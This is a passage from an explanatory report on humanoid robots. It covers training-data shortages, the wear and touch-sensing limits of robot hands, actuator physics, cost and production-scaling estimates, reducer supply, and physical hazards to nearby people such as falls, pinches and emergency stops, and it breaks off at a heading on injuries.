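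Each way of getting more data has a drawback. Simulation works well for walking, but soft cloth and sliding contact are harder to simulate accurately. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't record forces or joint commands. Remote-controlled demonstrations record the robot's commands, but an hour of data takes an hour of somebody's work. If 1,000 people each gave demonstrations for 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, they would produce two million hours of data for $60 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, though the data would be much less useful if it all came from the same few rooms.

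If the shortage eases, robots could improve abruptly. Companies already have the computing power to train robot models with 100 times as much computation, and Generalist's results suggest that more pretraining data and computation improve performance. Epoch AI's February ratings are therefore a poor guide to what robots will be able to do in two years.

Cheaper actuators could speed this up indirectly. A thousand robots at $30,000 each would add $30 million to the $60 million in wages, so even free robots would cut the first year's cost by only a third. Lower prices would have a bigger effect by leading customers to buy more robots for useful work in more varied places. These robots can collect data as they work, and every failure that a person corrects could become a training example.

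## Do hands, touch and wear limit robots more than energy does?

Hands, touch and wear usually limit robots more than energy does in work that needs hands. A robot can swap an empty battery in minutes, but a many-jointed hand may last only weeks in continuous use. The Chinese newspaper article *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！* (时代周报, 2026) cites a report that Tesla's robot hands lasted six weeks in parcel-sorting training and cost over $6,000 each. Replacing the hands and other worn parts came to nearly $100,000 per robot per year. Even if the robot worked around the clock, that would be about $11 an hour, over 100 times the electricity cost of the illustrative 35-kilogram robot. The Tesla figures are second-hand and describe a hand still in development, but even if the parts lasted ten times as long, they would still cost far more than the electricity.

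It is harder to say whether software limits robots more than all of their hardware does.

### Bodies or software?

Remote control gives a rough way to tell whether software or hardware is limiting a robot. If a person steering the robot can do a job that the robot can't do alone, the robot lacks the right software. If the person can do the job by hand but not by steering the robot, the robot lacks the right hardware.

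A participant in the online forum debate *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that software matching a human operator would make robots very profitable even with today's bodies, because remotely controlled robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a very capable AI system should be able to as well.

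Ajeya Cotra takes a similar view in her debate with Lee. She compares humanoids with self-driving cars, where she thinks software was also the bigger obstacle. Companies already build humanoids by the thousand, so AI systems that became good enough to control them would have many available. She concedes that the hands may be inadequate.

Timothy Lee names two gaps in robot hardware. One is the hand, and the other combines energy efficiency, reliability and repair cost. He says few businesses would want a robot that had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had failed, however good its software. He gives the real example of Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that drives at four miles an hour. It seemed to work well when he saw it six years earlier, but it still isn't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, upkeep and thin margins held it back, though he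 says he doesn't know exactly why.

The remote-control argument is good evidence of what today's robot bodies can do over an afternoon, but not of what they can do over a year, which is Lee's worry. Hardware and software limits also interact. As another forum participant notes, perfect software could get a lot of work out of cheap hardware, while imperfect software needs better sensors and tidier surroundings.

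### Rodney Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, doubts that today's training methods can produce skilled hands. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

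Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that people already knew how to record and transmit. For example, telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch. Tesla and Figure AI had chosen to train their robots on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. Remote-controlled demonstrations have a similar flaw, because the robot learns from an operator who feels little or nothing through it.

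The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws, because the woman did light the match. She took four times as long, but many robots today are at least that slow. However, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video doesn't have. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

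One reply is that robots can use different senses. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, compares this to self-driving cars, which use lidar and radar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. Some touch sensors contain a small camera that films a soft gel from the inside as it presses against an object. This produces ordinary video, which is easy to store and learn from. But Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* that two commercial versions record at most 30 images per second. That is too slow to follow the vibrations people feel through a tool, which reach about 500 per second. Another commercial sensor takes 1,000 readings per second, but the field has no standard format for touch data.

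Another reply is that precise work doesn't always need a complex hand. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot used two-fingered grippers. Fabisch and colleagues mention that the winner of a race for people with powered arm prostheses used a simple hook operated by body movements. A skilled person can evidently do a lot with a hook, though they can also feel some of the load through its harness.

The same team reviewed 125 papers on robotic hands and recorded which kinds of task each of 93 hands had performed. Hands with more joints had done more kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.50 (1 would be a perfect match). But complex hands were not significantly better at moving an object within their grasp. A two-fingered gripper with one motor could move an object in three ways by pushing it against its surroundings. Three hands with four motors each could move an object in all six ways (three directions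 and three rotations).

Hands with touch sensors had also done more kinds of task, but there were only 13 such hands. The review automatically credited one skill to any touch-sensing hand that could adapt to a cylinder, so its method produced part of the correlation. The review therefore supports Brooks better on general-purpose robots than on robots that do one job. A gripper may be enough to load the same part all day, but a household robot needs a wide range of skills.

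### Why it is hard to power a finger

The table compares a human hand with four robot hands. The strength figures come from Fabisch and colleagues, Inference Magazine and Honda, and are only roughly comparable because some measure squeezing and others lifting. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Muscles or motors | Strength | Touch sensing |
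|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 24 | over 30 muscles | squeezes with up to 662 N (strong young man), lifts 20 kg or more | about 17,000 receptors |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 24, of which 20 controllable | — | lifts 4 kg | — |
| BarrettHand (three fingers) | 8 | 4 | — | — |
| Tesla Optimus | 22, plus 3 in the forearm | 25 | — | sensors under a soft layer |
| Honda | — | — | 50 N | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip |

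Robot hands have nearly as many joints as human hands, but they are still weaker and have a poorer sense of touch. Honda's hand can thread a needle, but we can't tell from a demonstration how often it succeeds.

Strength is difficult because motors produce less torque for their weight as they shrink. Halving a motor in every dimension cuts its weight to an eighth. At the same current per square millimetre of wire, its torque falls to a sixteenth, because an eighth as much material produces the force, which then acts at half the radius. Eight of these small motors would therefore weigh as much as the large one but produce only half its torque. A single small motor would give off 32 times as much heat as the large one if it produced the same torque, and Inference Magazine writes that, in the limit, a shrinking motor becomes a "heat machine".

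A higher gear ratio can make up for the lost torque, but the small motor would need 16 times the ratio. The finger would then move more slowly, and its rotor would be about eight times as hard to turn by pushing on the finger. When such a finger hits a table, the shock goes into its gears, and a gear half the size can withstand only about an eighth of the torque.

High gearing also makes it hard for a robot to sense touch, because gearbox friction masks small forces from the fingertip. With a gear ratio below about 10, a robot can estimate those forces from the motor's current, without a separate torque sensor. Better actuators could therefore improve dexterity as well as energy efficiency. A small motor that produced more torque per watt would need less gearing, so the finger could detect smaller forces and survive harder knocks.

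The largest muscles that move the human hand are in the forearm and pull the fingers through tendons. Tesla copied this arrangement for its Optimus robot. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* reports that all the new hand's actuators are in the forearm, and Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* counts 25 of them. Larger motors fit there, but they crowd the forearm, and the tendons add friction and stretch. According to 钛媒体's *谁在卡灵巧手的脖子？*, a Chinese article from July 2026, trouble with the combined hand and forearm forced Tesla to pause part of its production and left it with a stock of robots without hands.

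Artificial muscles might be more useful in hands than anywhere else in a robot, if engineers can make them last longer. The force of an electrohydraulic muscle depends on the area of its electrodes, so halving all its dimensions leaves it with a quarter of the force and roughly an eighth of the weight. If the lever at the joint is also half as long, the muscle's torque per kilogram stays about the same, whereas a motor's would fall by half. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is funding a related design for finger joints, in which electrodes squeeze layers of liquid droplets. It also funds work on clutches that would let several joints share a gearbox.

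### How robots wear out

Gear teeth grind down, or chip when a finger hits something hard. Tendons stretch, rub against their guides and eventually snap. Cables that bend with a joint can break inside their insulation. Doubling the load on a ball bearing cuts its life to about an eighth. Heat slowly destroys the insulation on a motor's coils, and a common engineering rule is that every extra 10°C halves the insulation's life. Efficient actuators run cooler, so they should last longer where heat causes the damage.

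O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that a robot's total powered-on time often includes overheating stops, resets and human interventions. AgiBot, which makes robots with liquid-cooled joints, has proposed counting only the hours a robot works autonomously, adjusted for its output relative to a person's.

Hands have the shortest reported lives. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a manager at an unnamed robot company says that some of its hands broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. They were cheap, at under 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a pair. Their manufacturer, Inspire Robots, called the case an outlier and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, says leading brands' simpler hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse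 robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so such a hand would last one to two months. Geek+ says two-fingered grippers hardly have this problem but can't handle the million or so kinds of item a warehouse may stock. The company has settled on three fingers, which leave more room for sturdy motors and cables.

Complex hands don't seem to last any longer. In *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (杨, 2026), the chairman of a Chinese hand maker says that touch-sensing hands priced above 100,000 yuan last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. He has a reason to stress the problem, because his company is promoting a hand whose tendons take three minutes to replace, but his estimate agrees with those from Geek+ and Tesla. *特斯拉Optimus机器人产能较二季度翻10倍* (金融界, 2026) cites people familiar with Tesla's project who say that by September 2026 the company still hadn't solved the durability problems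 with its hands, and that some touch sensors also seemed unreliable. Tesla may lease its first robots instead of selling them, so that it can take them back and upgrade their parts.

Public failure records for whole robots are rare. After its deployment at BMW's Spartanburg plant, Figure AI said the forearm had failed most often because it packs three degrees of freedom into a tight, hot space. For its next model, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. It reported "minimal hardware failures" in more than 1,250 hours at the plant but didn't give a number, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate.

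In October 2026, a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days in a test meant to run until something failed (Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance*). It took 1.2 million steps, about as many as the robot at BMW took in its whole deployment. The test is good evidence that the legs can last, but it didn't test the hands. Figure AI's 200-hour parcel run did, but not for long. Each of its three robots handled about 83,000 packages, roughly a quarter of the lowest hand lifetime that Geek+ gives.

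Records are lacking partly because few humanoids do hard work yet. 程 (2026), in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住*, reports that only about 18% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and logistics. According to the same article, Beijing's city government plans for humanoids to work for over 2,000 hours between failures by 2028, with a design life of more than five years. A robot that just met this target and worked 20 hours a day would still fail about every 100 days.

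AI systems could help engineers design better hands, but they can't make a 2,000-hour wear test take much less than 83 days. A hundred robots could log 2,000 hours between them in less than a day, but they would miss any fault that appears only after 1,000 hours of wear.

### How many technicians would 10,000 robots need?

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 robots work 20 hours a day, each fails once per 100 working hours, and each repair takes a technician four hours. The robots work 200,000 hours a day between them, so 2,000 of them fail. Repairing them takes 8,000 hours, which is a day's work for 1,000 technicians on eight-hour shifts. In general:

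technicians = robots × daily hours × hours per repair ÷ (hours between failures × 8)

| Hours between failures | Hours per repair | Technicians on duty each day | Robots per technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| 500 | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 2,000 (Beijing's target) | 4 | 50 | 200 |

If technicians have two days off a week, the employer in the first row would need 1,400 of them on its payroll, plus attendants to deal with failed tasks. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, the 10,000 robots would need about 1,040 attendants a day at a 99% success rate per action, but only about 104 at 99.9%. Repairs would then take nearly ten times as much human work as failed tasks, so better software alone would still leave the employer with a large repair staff.

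More efficient actuators would reduce that staff only if they also made the robots break down less often. Quick-change parts could help more, because a site that can replace a whole hand in minutes can send the old one to a central workshop, where specialists work faster and don't have to travel. Robots could take over the swap fairly soon, since the operation is simple and always the same. Threading a new tendon through a finger is much harder for them because it requires dexterity and touch that their hands lack.

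## What do robots cost, and how fast could production grow?

A small humanoid robot now costs about as much as a new car, and a full-size one can cost over $100,000. Actuators make up a large share of the cost of parts, but cheaper actuators would lower robot prices by less than that share suggests. Production is rising fast, and if demand surged, reducers would probably run short first. An artificial muscle that needed no reducer would avoid that shortage, but reducer makers may well increase their output enough to end it before such a muscle is available.

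### Current prices

The cheapest walking robots have four legs. An entry-level model costs about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Industrial arms typically cost tens of thousands of dollars before installation.

Humanoid prices depend heavily on size. Unitree launched its small G1 in May 2024 at a starting price of 85,000 yuan, or about $12,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Across all the company's humanoids, the average price in the first nine months of 2025 was 167,600 yuan, about $24,000, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). UBTECH's full-size humanoids, over 160 centimetres tall, cost much more. The company sold 1,079 of them for $118 million in 2025, according to Shenzhen Development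 and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), which works out at about $109,000 each. Tesla is aiming for $20,000, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* by Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026).

Unitree's average robot price has fallen 72% since 2023, when it sold five full-size H1 robots at nearly 600,000 yuan each (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*). Much of that fall came from selling a smaller robot, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the same robot gets cheaper.

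Prices can also be far above costs. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* reports that Unitree kept 62.9% of its humanoid revenue as gross profit in the same nine months of 2025. That leaves about $8,900 per robot for parts and assembly. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that parts typically cost $30,000 to $150,000 per humanoid. Unitree's costs are probably so low because most of its humanoids are small and it makes many components itself.

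### How much of the price comes from actuators?

McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts the share at more than 30% for high-end robots and more than 50% for some basic ones without dexterous hands. The share is lower in high-end robots because they also contain expensive chips, sensors and hands. Estimates also differ in whether they count the hands as actuators.

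Actuators account for a much smaller share of a robot's selling price than of its parts cost. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that in 2035 the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000, including $4,000 for the body's actuators and $1,400 for the hands, and that the robot will sell for $20,000 to $30,000. Halving the cost of the body's actuators would then cut the parts cost by 18%, but it would cut the price by only 7 to 10% if the maker passed on the whole saving.

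The result is similar for Unitree today. If actuators account for half of the $8,900 cost of each robot, halving their price would save about $2,200, or 9% of the robot's average selling price. A competitor willing to accept a lower profit could cut the robot's price by far more without changing the hardware.

### What does a learning curve predict?

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time production doubles:

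cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)ⁿ

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates how far the cost of humanoid robots could fall as production grows. He starts from $100,000 per robot and assumes the cost falls 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar energy. After ten doublings, production would be about 1,000 times higher and each robot would cost about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰).

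The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd cites estimates of 5 to 40% from other industries. At 5%, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost about $600.

A single learning rate for the whole robot is also too simple. Factories already make motors, batteries and cameras in huge numbers for other products, so a thousandfold increase in humanoids would not mean ten doublings in production of those parts. Reducers, touch sensors and dexterous hands can probably get cheaper by a larger factor, because manufacturers have less experience making them.

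Todd thinks the cost of a humanoid could eventually fall to $1,000–$2,000, because it contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. But weight is a poor guide to the cost of precision parts. Much of the cost of a reducer comes from machining and testing, which don't become ten times cheaper because the part is light.

### What does an hour of robot work cost?

A robot's price matters less than what it costs per hour of useful work. The basic calculation is:

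hourly cost = price ÷ lifetime hours + yearly repairs ÷ yearly hours + electricity

Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts three years, works 20 hours a day and needs repairs that cost a third of its price each year. The purchase price works out to $1.37 per hour of work, and repairs add another $1.37. Electricity adds 10 cents, the same as for the illustrative 493-watt robot. The total is $2.84 per hour, fairly close to the $2 that Roland Berger projects for 2035. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

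| Change | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.84 |
| Movement takes half as much energy | $2.80 |
| Half-price actuators make the robot 10% cheaper | $2.56 |
| Repairs cost half as much | $2.15 |
| One attendant on $30 an hour for every 24 robots | $4.09 |
| The robot lasts one year | $5.58 |
| It works 8 hours a day, with the same yearly repair bill | $6.95 |
| It works at a third of human speed | $8.51 per hour of human work |
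| One attendant for every four robots | $10.34 |
| Running the AI model costs $10 an hour | $12.84 |
| Replacement parts cost $100,000 a year, as reported for Tesla | $15.17 |

In this table, repairs affect the result most, followed by the cost of running the AI model and the amount of human help. More efficient actuators hardly change the result unless they also last longer.

The $10 for the AI model is Todd's estimate of what it might cost at first, based on the price of an expensive OpenAI model. He expects the cost to fall threefold each year, to about $1 after two years. At $10 an hour for the model, a robot that worked at a third of human speed would cost about $39 for each hour of human work it replaced, more than the $30 for the worker in Binder's calculation.

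### How many robots are companies making, and who buys them?

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that humanoid production had been doubling every six months. Manufacturers also made about 81,000 quadrupeds, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000 (DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026)).

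Other counts for the first half differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one count of 19,100 robots worldwide and another, from a Chinese industry alliance, of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). All the counts show that shipments rose several-fold in a year, but none measures how many of the robots do useful work.

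Most humanoids probably do little physical labour. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and another 19% went to service and guidance. The 18% that went to manufacturing and logistics was only about 4,000 humanoids. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" can include robots hired to perform at shopping centres.

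Two Chinese companies dominate the market. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half and Unitree more than 7,000, together about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's delays show that a car company cannot simply switch to making robots. Its robot's hands and forearms held up production, and McKinsey notes that Elon Musk has also blamed a shortage of magnets.

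### How fast could factories expand?

Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory could realistically be built in China in 6 to 9 months with unlimited funding, since Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant usually takes two years or more, although a company could convert an American car factory in 6 to 10 months.

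By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. A large industrial country could manage both the construction and the staffing.

*Humanoid Robots in 2026* (evidenceengineering) describes a new production line in Foshan, China, that assembles a humanoid every 30 minutes and has a target of 10,000 a year. Meeting that target would require running the line for nearly 14 hours every day. Building 10 million robots a year would take 1,000 such lines, all with a reliable supply of parts.

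Denain and Rivière also looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand. American fighter-plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so its yearly growth factor became 2.2 times as large. In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

The other cases vary widely. Growth in American synthetic rubber production rose from almost nothing to 4.65-fold a year, while growth in small attack drone production sped up by only about a fifth after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Useful robots could attract more money than any of these products, but investors cannot order whole industries to change what they make, as governments at war can.

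### Why reducers could run short

Today's supply of most parts would be more than enough. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are much scarcer, and one humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them.

Denain and Rivière based their limit on a fairly simple humanoid. It has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal reducers, which use a wobbling disc. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids. The supply of strain wave reducers, which use a thin, flexible gear, would be enough for about a million.

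The limit is approximate. It assumes that humanoid makers could buy the world's entire supply of reducers, although factory arms and machine tools need them too. But it also assumes a fixed mix of reducer types. If designers could swap one type for another freely, the same 17 million reducers would be enough for about 770,000 robots.

Dexterous hands could make the shortage much worse. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that demand for reducers per robot could triple or more if many companies chose such complex hands, and today's suppliers may not be equipped to make enough reducers that fit in fingers. Robots with simple grippers would avoid most of this problem.

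Reducers are not an immediate obstacle to the growth market researchers expect. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. Both are close to what today's reducer output could theoretically support, and that output is growing. The shortage would become serious if robots suddenly became useful enough for millions of buyers.

### What if demand surged at the end of 2027?

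Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, and that demand for them becomes almost unlimited. They expect humanoid production to have reached about 200,000 a year by then. This estimate looks reasonable given the 2026 figures. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to about 64,000 a year, so output would have to double roughly every ten months to reach 200,000.

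Applying the wartime growth rates for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière then lower this range because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and would still be short of reducers. Their estimates of the annual production rate at the end of 2030 are:

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
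| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production could grow soonest, because drones don't need precision reducers and small workshops can assemble them. Concerns about large numbers of machines should therefore include drones as well as humanoids.

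If Todd's learning curve started at $100,000 per robot with the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, the cost would fall to about $19,000 to $23,000 at production of 1.5 to 3 million a year, and to under $13,000 at 10 million a year. Costs might fall more slowly in a real surge, however, because companies would bid up the price of scarce reducers.

Todd reaches a much higher production estimate by comparing robots with cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. But a billion of the humanoids in the Epoch AI study would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Todd's comparison shows that the world has enough metal and factory space, but car factories may not be able to supply the joints.

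Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves. They also assume that people manage the expansion, so very capable AI systems might achieve more than estimated.

### Would a muscle without a reducer remove the limit?

Replacing every motor and reducer with an artificial muscle would remove the tightest limit on parts, but the robot would still need sensors to measure its joints. According to Denain and Rivière, today's supplies of high-resolution encoders and torque sensors are each enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. The muscle would therefore raise the theoretical maximum from 500,000 to 1.25 million, a factor of 2.5.

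Reducer makers already plan a similar increase. Based on those plans, Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surges, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

| Change in supply | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Current reducer output | 500,000 |
| Muscles replace all reducers, sensor output stays the same | 1.25 million |
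| Reducer output doubles, other parts keep pace | about 1 million |
| Reducer output quadruples, other parts keep pace | about 2 million |
| Reducer output rises 10- to 30-fold, other parts keep pace | 5–15 million |

Companies' own figures make the smaller increases look believable. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* reports that the Chinese reducer maker Leaderdrive increased its revenue by 39% in the first half of 2026, a pace that would double revenue in just over two years. GearKo says it has raised its yearly capacity from 400,000 to one million planetary and strain wave reducers. EYOU, which supplies AgiBot, plans to expand its capacity from 100,000 complete joints a year towards 300,000, according to Hotel.report. At 28 joints per robot, 300,000 would supply only about 11,000 humanoids.

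Competition is also making reducers cheaper. Humanoid.guide (2026) puts Chinese suppliers' cost advantage at 30 to 70%. A robot maker that switches to a Chinese supplier could therefore save about as much on reducers as many inventors of new actuators hope to save, without redesigning the robot.

Artificial muscles would need their own supply chain, including flawless plastic film, high-voltage converters and machines to test millions of pouches. A robot with 28 joints and two muscles per joint would need 56 muscles. If each muscle lasted a month in continuous work, a million of these robots would use about 670 million muscles a year. Packaging factories already make simple pouches in enormous numbers, so the volume is possible, but muscle pouches would also have to withstand thousands of volts.

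Starting an industry also takes time. The United States needed four years to build its synthetic-rubber industry, even with wartime urgency and government money. If companies began mass-producing muscles only when demand surged at the end of 2027, a similar effort would last until the end of 2031. By then, reducer output would probably have at least quadrupled.

Artificial muscles could help sooner if companies used them only in hands. Optimus has 50 of its 78 actuators in its hands, so replacing those would remove nearly two-thirds of the motors while leaving proven ones in the legs. In the longer run, muscles could also reduce dependence on magnets. McKinsey estimates that China controls about 90% of magnet processing and refining, and China's export licensing has already disrupted the market. A Western company can build a reducer factory in about two years, but magnets may be much harder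 to replace.

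## What harm can robots do to people near them, and which safeguards apply?

A robot can hit people, crush their fingers or fall on them. For a full-size humanoid at walking pace, falling is the most dangerous of these. Fences and emergency stops protect people well from a factory arm but work poorly for a humanoid, because it needs power to stay upright and may choose its own movements. Most rules written with such robots in mind had not taken effect by December 2026.

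### Blows, pinches and falls

How badly a blow hurts depends largely on the energy behind it:

energy of a moving robot = ½ × mass × speed²

energy released by a fall = mass × gravity × drop of the centre of mass

If a 70-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules (70 × 9.81 × 0.8). The table compares this with the energy of other movements by the same robot. The last column gives the height from which a seven-kilogram bowling ball would need to fall to have the same energy.

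| Movement | Energy | Bowling ball dropped from |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, swinging at 2 m/s | 8 J | 12 cm |
| Walking at 0.5 m/s | 9 J | 13 cm |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 35 J | 51 cm |
| Falling over | 550 J | 8 m |
| Running at 7 m/s | 1,700 J | 25 m |

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) recounts that a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of seven metres per second. The robot had its own lane and a support crew.

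China's new humanoid standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll, according to *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Slowing from 1 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the robot's kinetic energy by three-quarters. But the robot could still release 550 joules by falling.

A person under a falling robot wouldn't absorb all of that, because the floor and the robot's own frame would take some of it. The force also depends on how quickly the robot stops:

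average force = energy ÷ stopping distance

An 8-joule blow from a robot arm that stops over 5 millimetres produces an average force of 1,600 newtons. Padding that compresses by 4 centimetres reduces the average force to 200 newtons.

A highly geared arm also hits harder. Suppose an elbow motor has a 100-gram, disc-shaped rotor with a radius of 3 centimetres. With a 100:1 reducer, the rotor adds as much inertia as a 1.8-kilogram weight in the robot's hand, half a metre from the elbow. With a 10:1 reducer, it adds only as much as an 18-gram weight.

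A robot joint can pinch a person even when it moves slowly. The small Unitree G1 has joints that can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). At 100 newton-metres, a finger caught 5 centimetres from the joint's axis could experience a force of 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. The joint keeps squeezing until the controller detects the problem or somebody stops it.

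### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

A factory arm is usually safe without power. The floor supports its weight, and many arms have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open. When the power fails, the springs clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is.

A biped stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power while it is leaning by three degrees, it hits the floor in about a second, or sooner if its knees buckle, and it could hit that person if they are standing next to it. Locking the joints doesn't prevent the fall, because a rigid body also topples if it leans too far.

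In a safer stop, the robot kneels or sits down before switching off its motors. But its sensors, software and battery must keep working for a second or two while it does this, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A designer can add a separate safety controller with its own small battery, or avoid the problem by using a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power.

The right way to stop also depends on the task. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should put the pan down before kneeling. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define in advance which state a robot enters when it loses permission to act.

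### Would artificial muscles make robots safer?

Artificial muscles would probably reduce the harm from a robot's blows much more than the harm from its falls. If they halved the arm's effective mass to 2 kilograms, a blow at the same speed would carry 4 joules instead of 8, and a soft limb would also spread the blow over a longer distance. Even if the whole robot became 10 kilograms lighter, a fall would release about 470 joules.

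They also bring new hazards. Pneumatic muscles hold compressed air, which escapes suddenly if the muscle bursts. Electrohydraulic muscles store electric charge at high voltage. In the earlier example with polypropylene film and 8,000 volts, every 100 square centimetres of closed electrode holds about 0.17 joules. A muscle with 600 square centimetres therefore stores about one joule, enough for a painful shock. Ten such muscles store about ten joules, which could be lethal if they all discharged through one person. Good insulation and separate circuits would make such a discharge unlikely.

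A charged artificial muscle keeps pulling with almost no current, so cutting the power may not release its grip. Someone whose arm was trapped could press the emergency stop and remain trapped. A motor with low gearing and no brake would let go, but a braked or highly geared joint can also lock when the power is cut.

A resistor could drain the charge, but it would undermine the muscle's main advantage. For the one-joule muscle, a 100-megohm resistor would remove nearly two-thirds of the charge in about three seconds. It would also draw 0.64 watts whenever the muscle was at full voltage, nearly 70 times what the whole muscle-driven leg from Zurich used to hold itself up. A switch that closes only when the power fails would avoid this loss. In a power failure, though, the limb would drop whatever it was holding, so the designer has to decide whether a trapped person or a falling load is the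 bigger danger.

### Injuries so far

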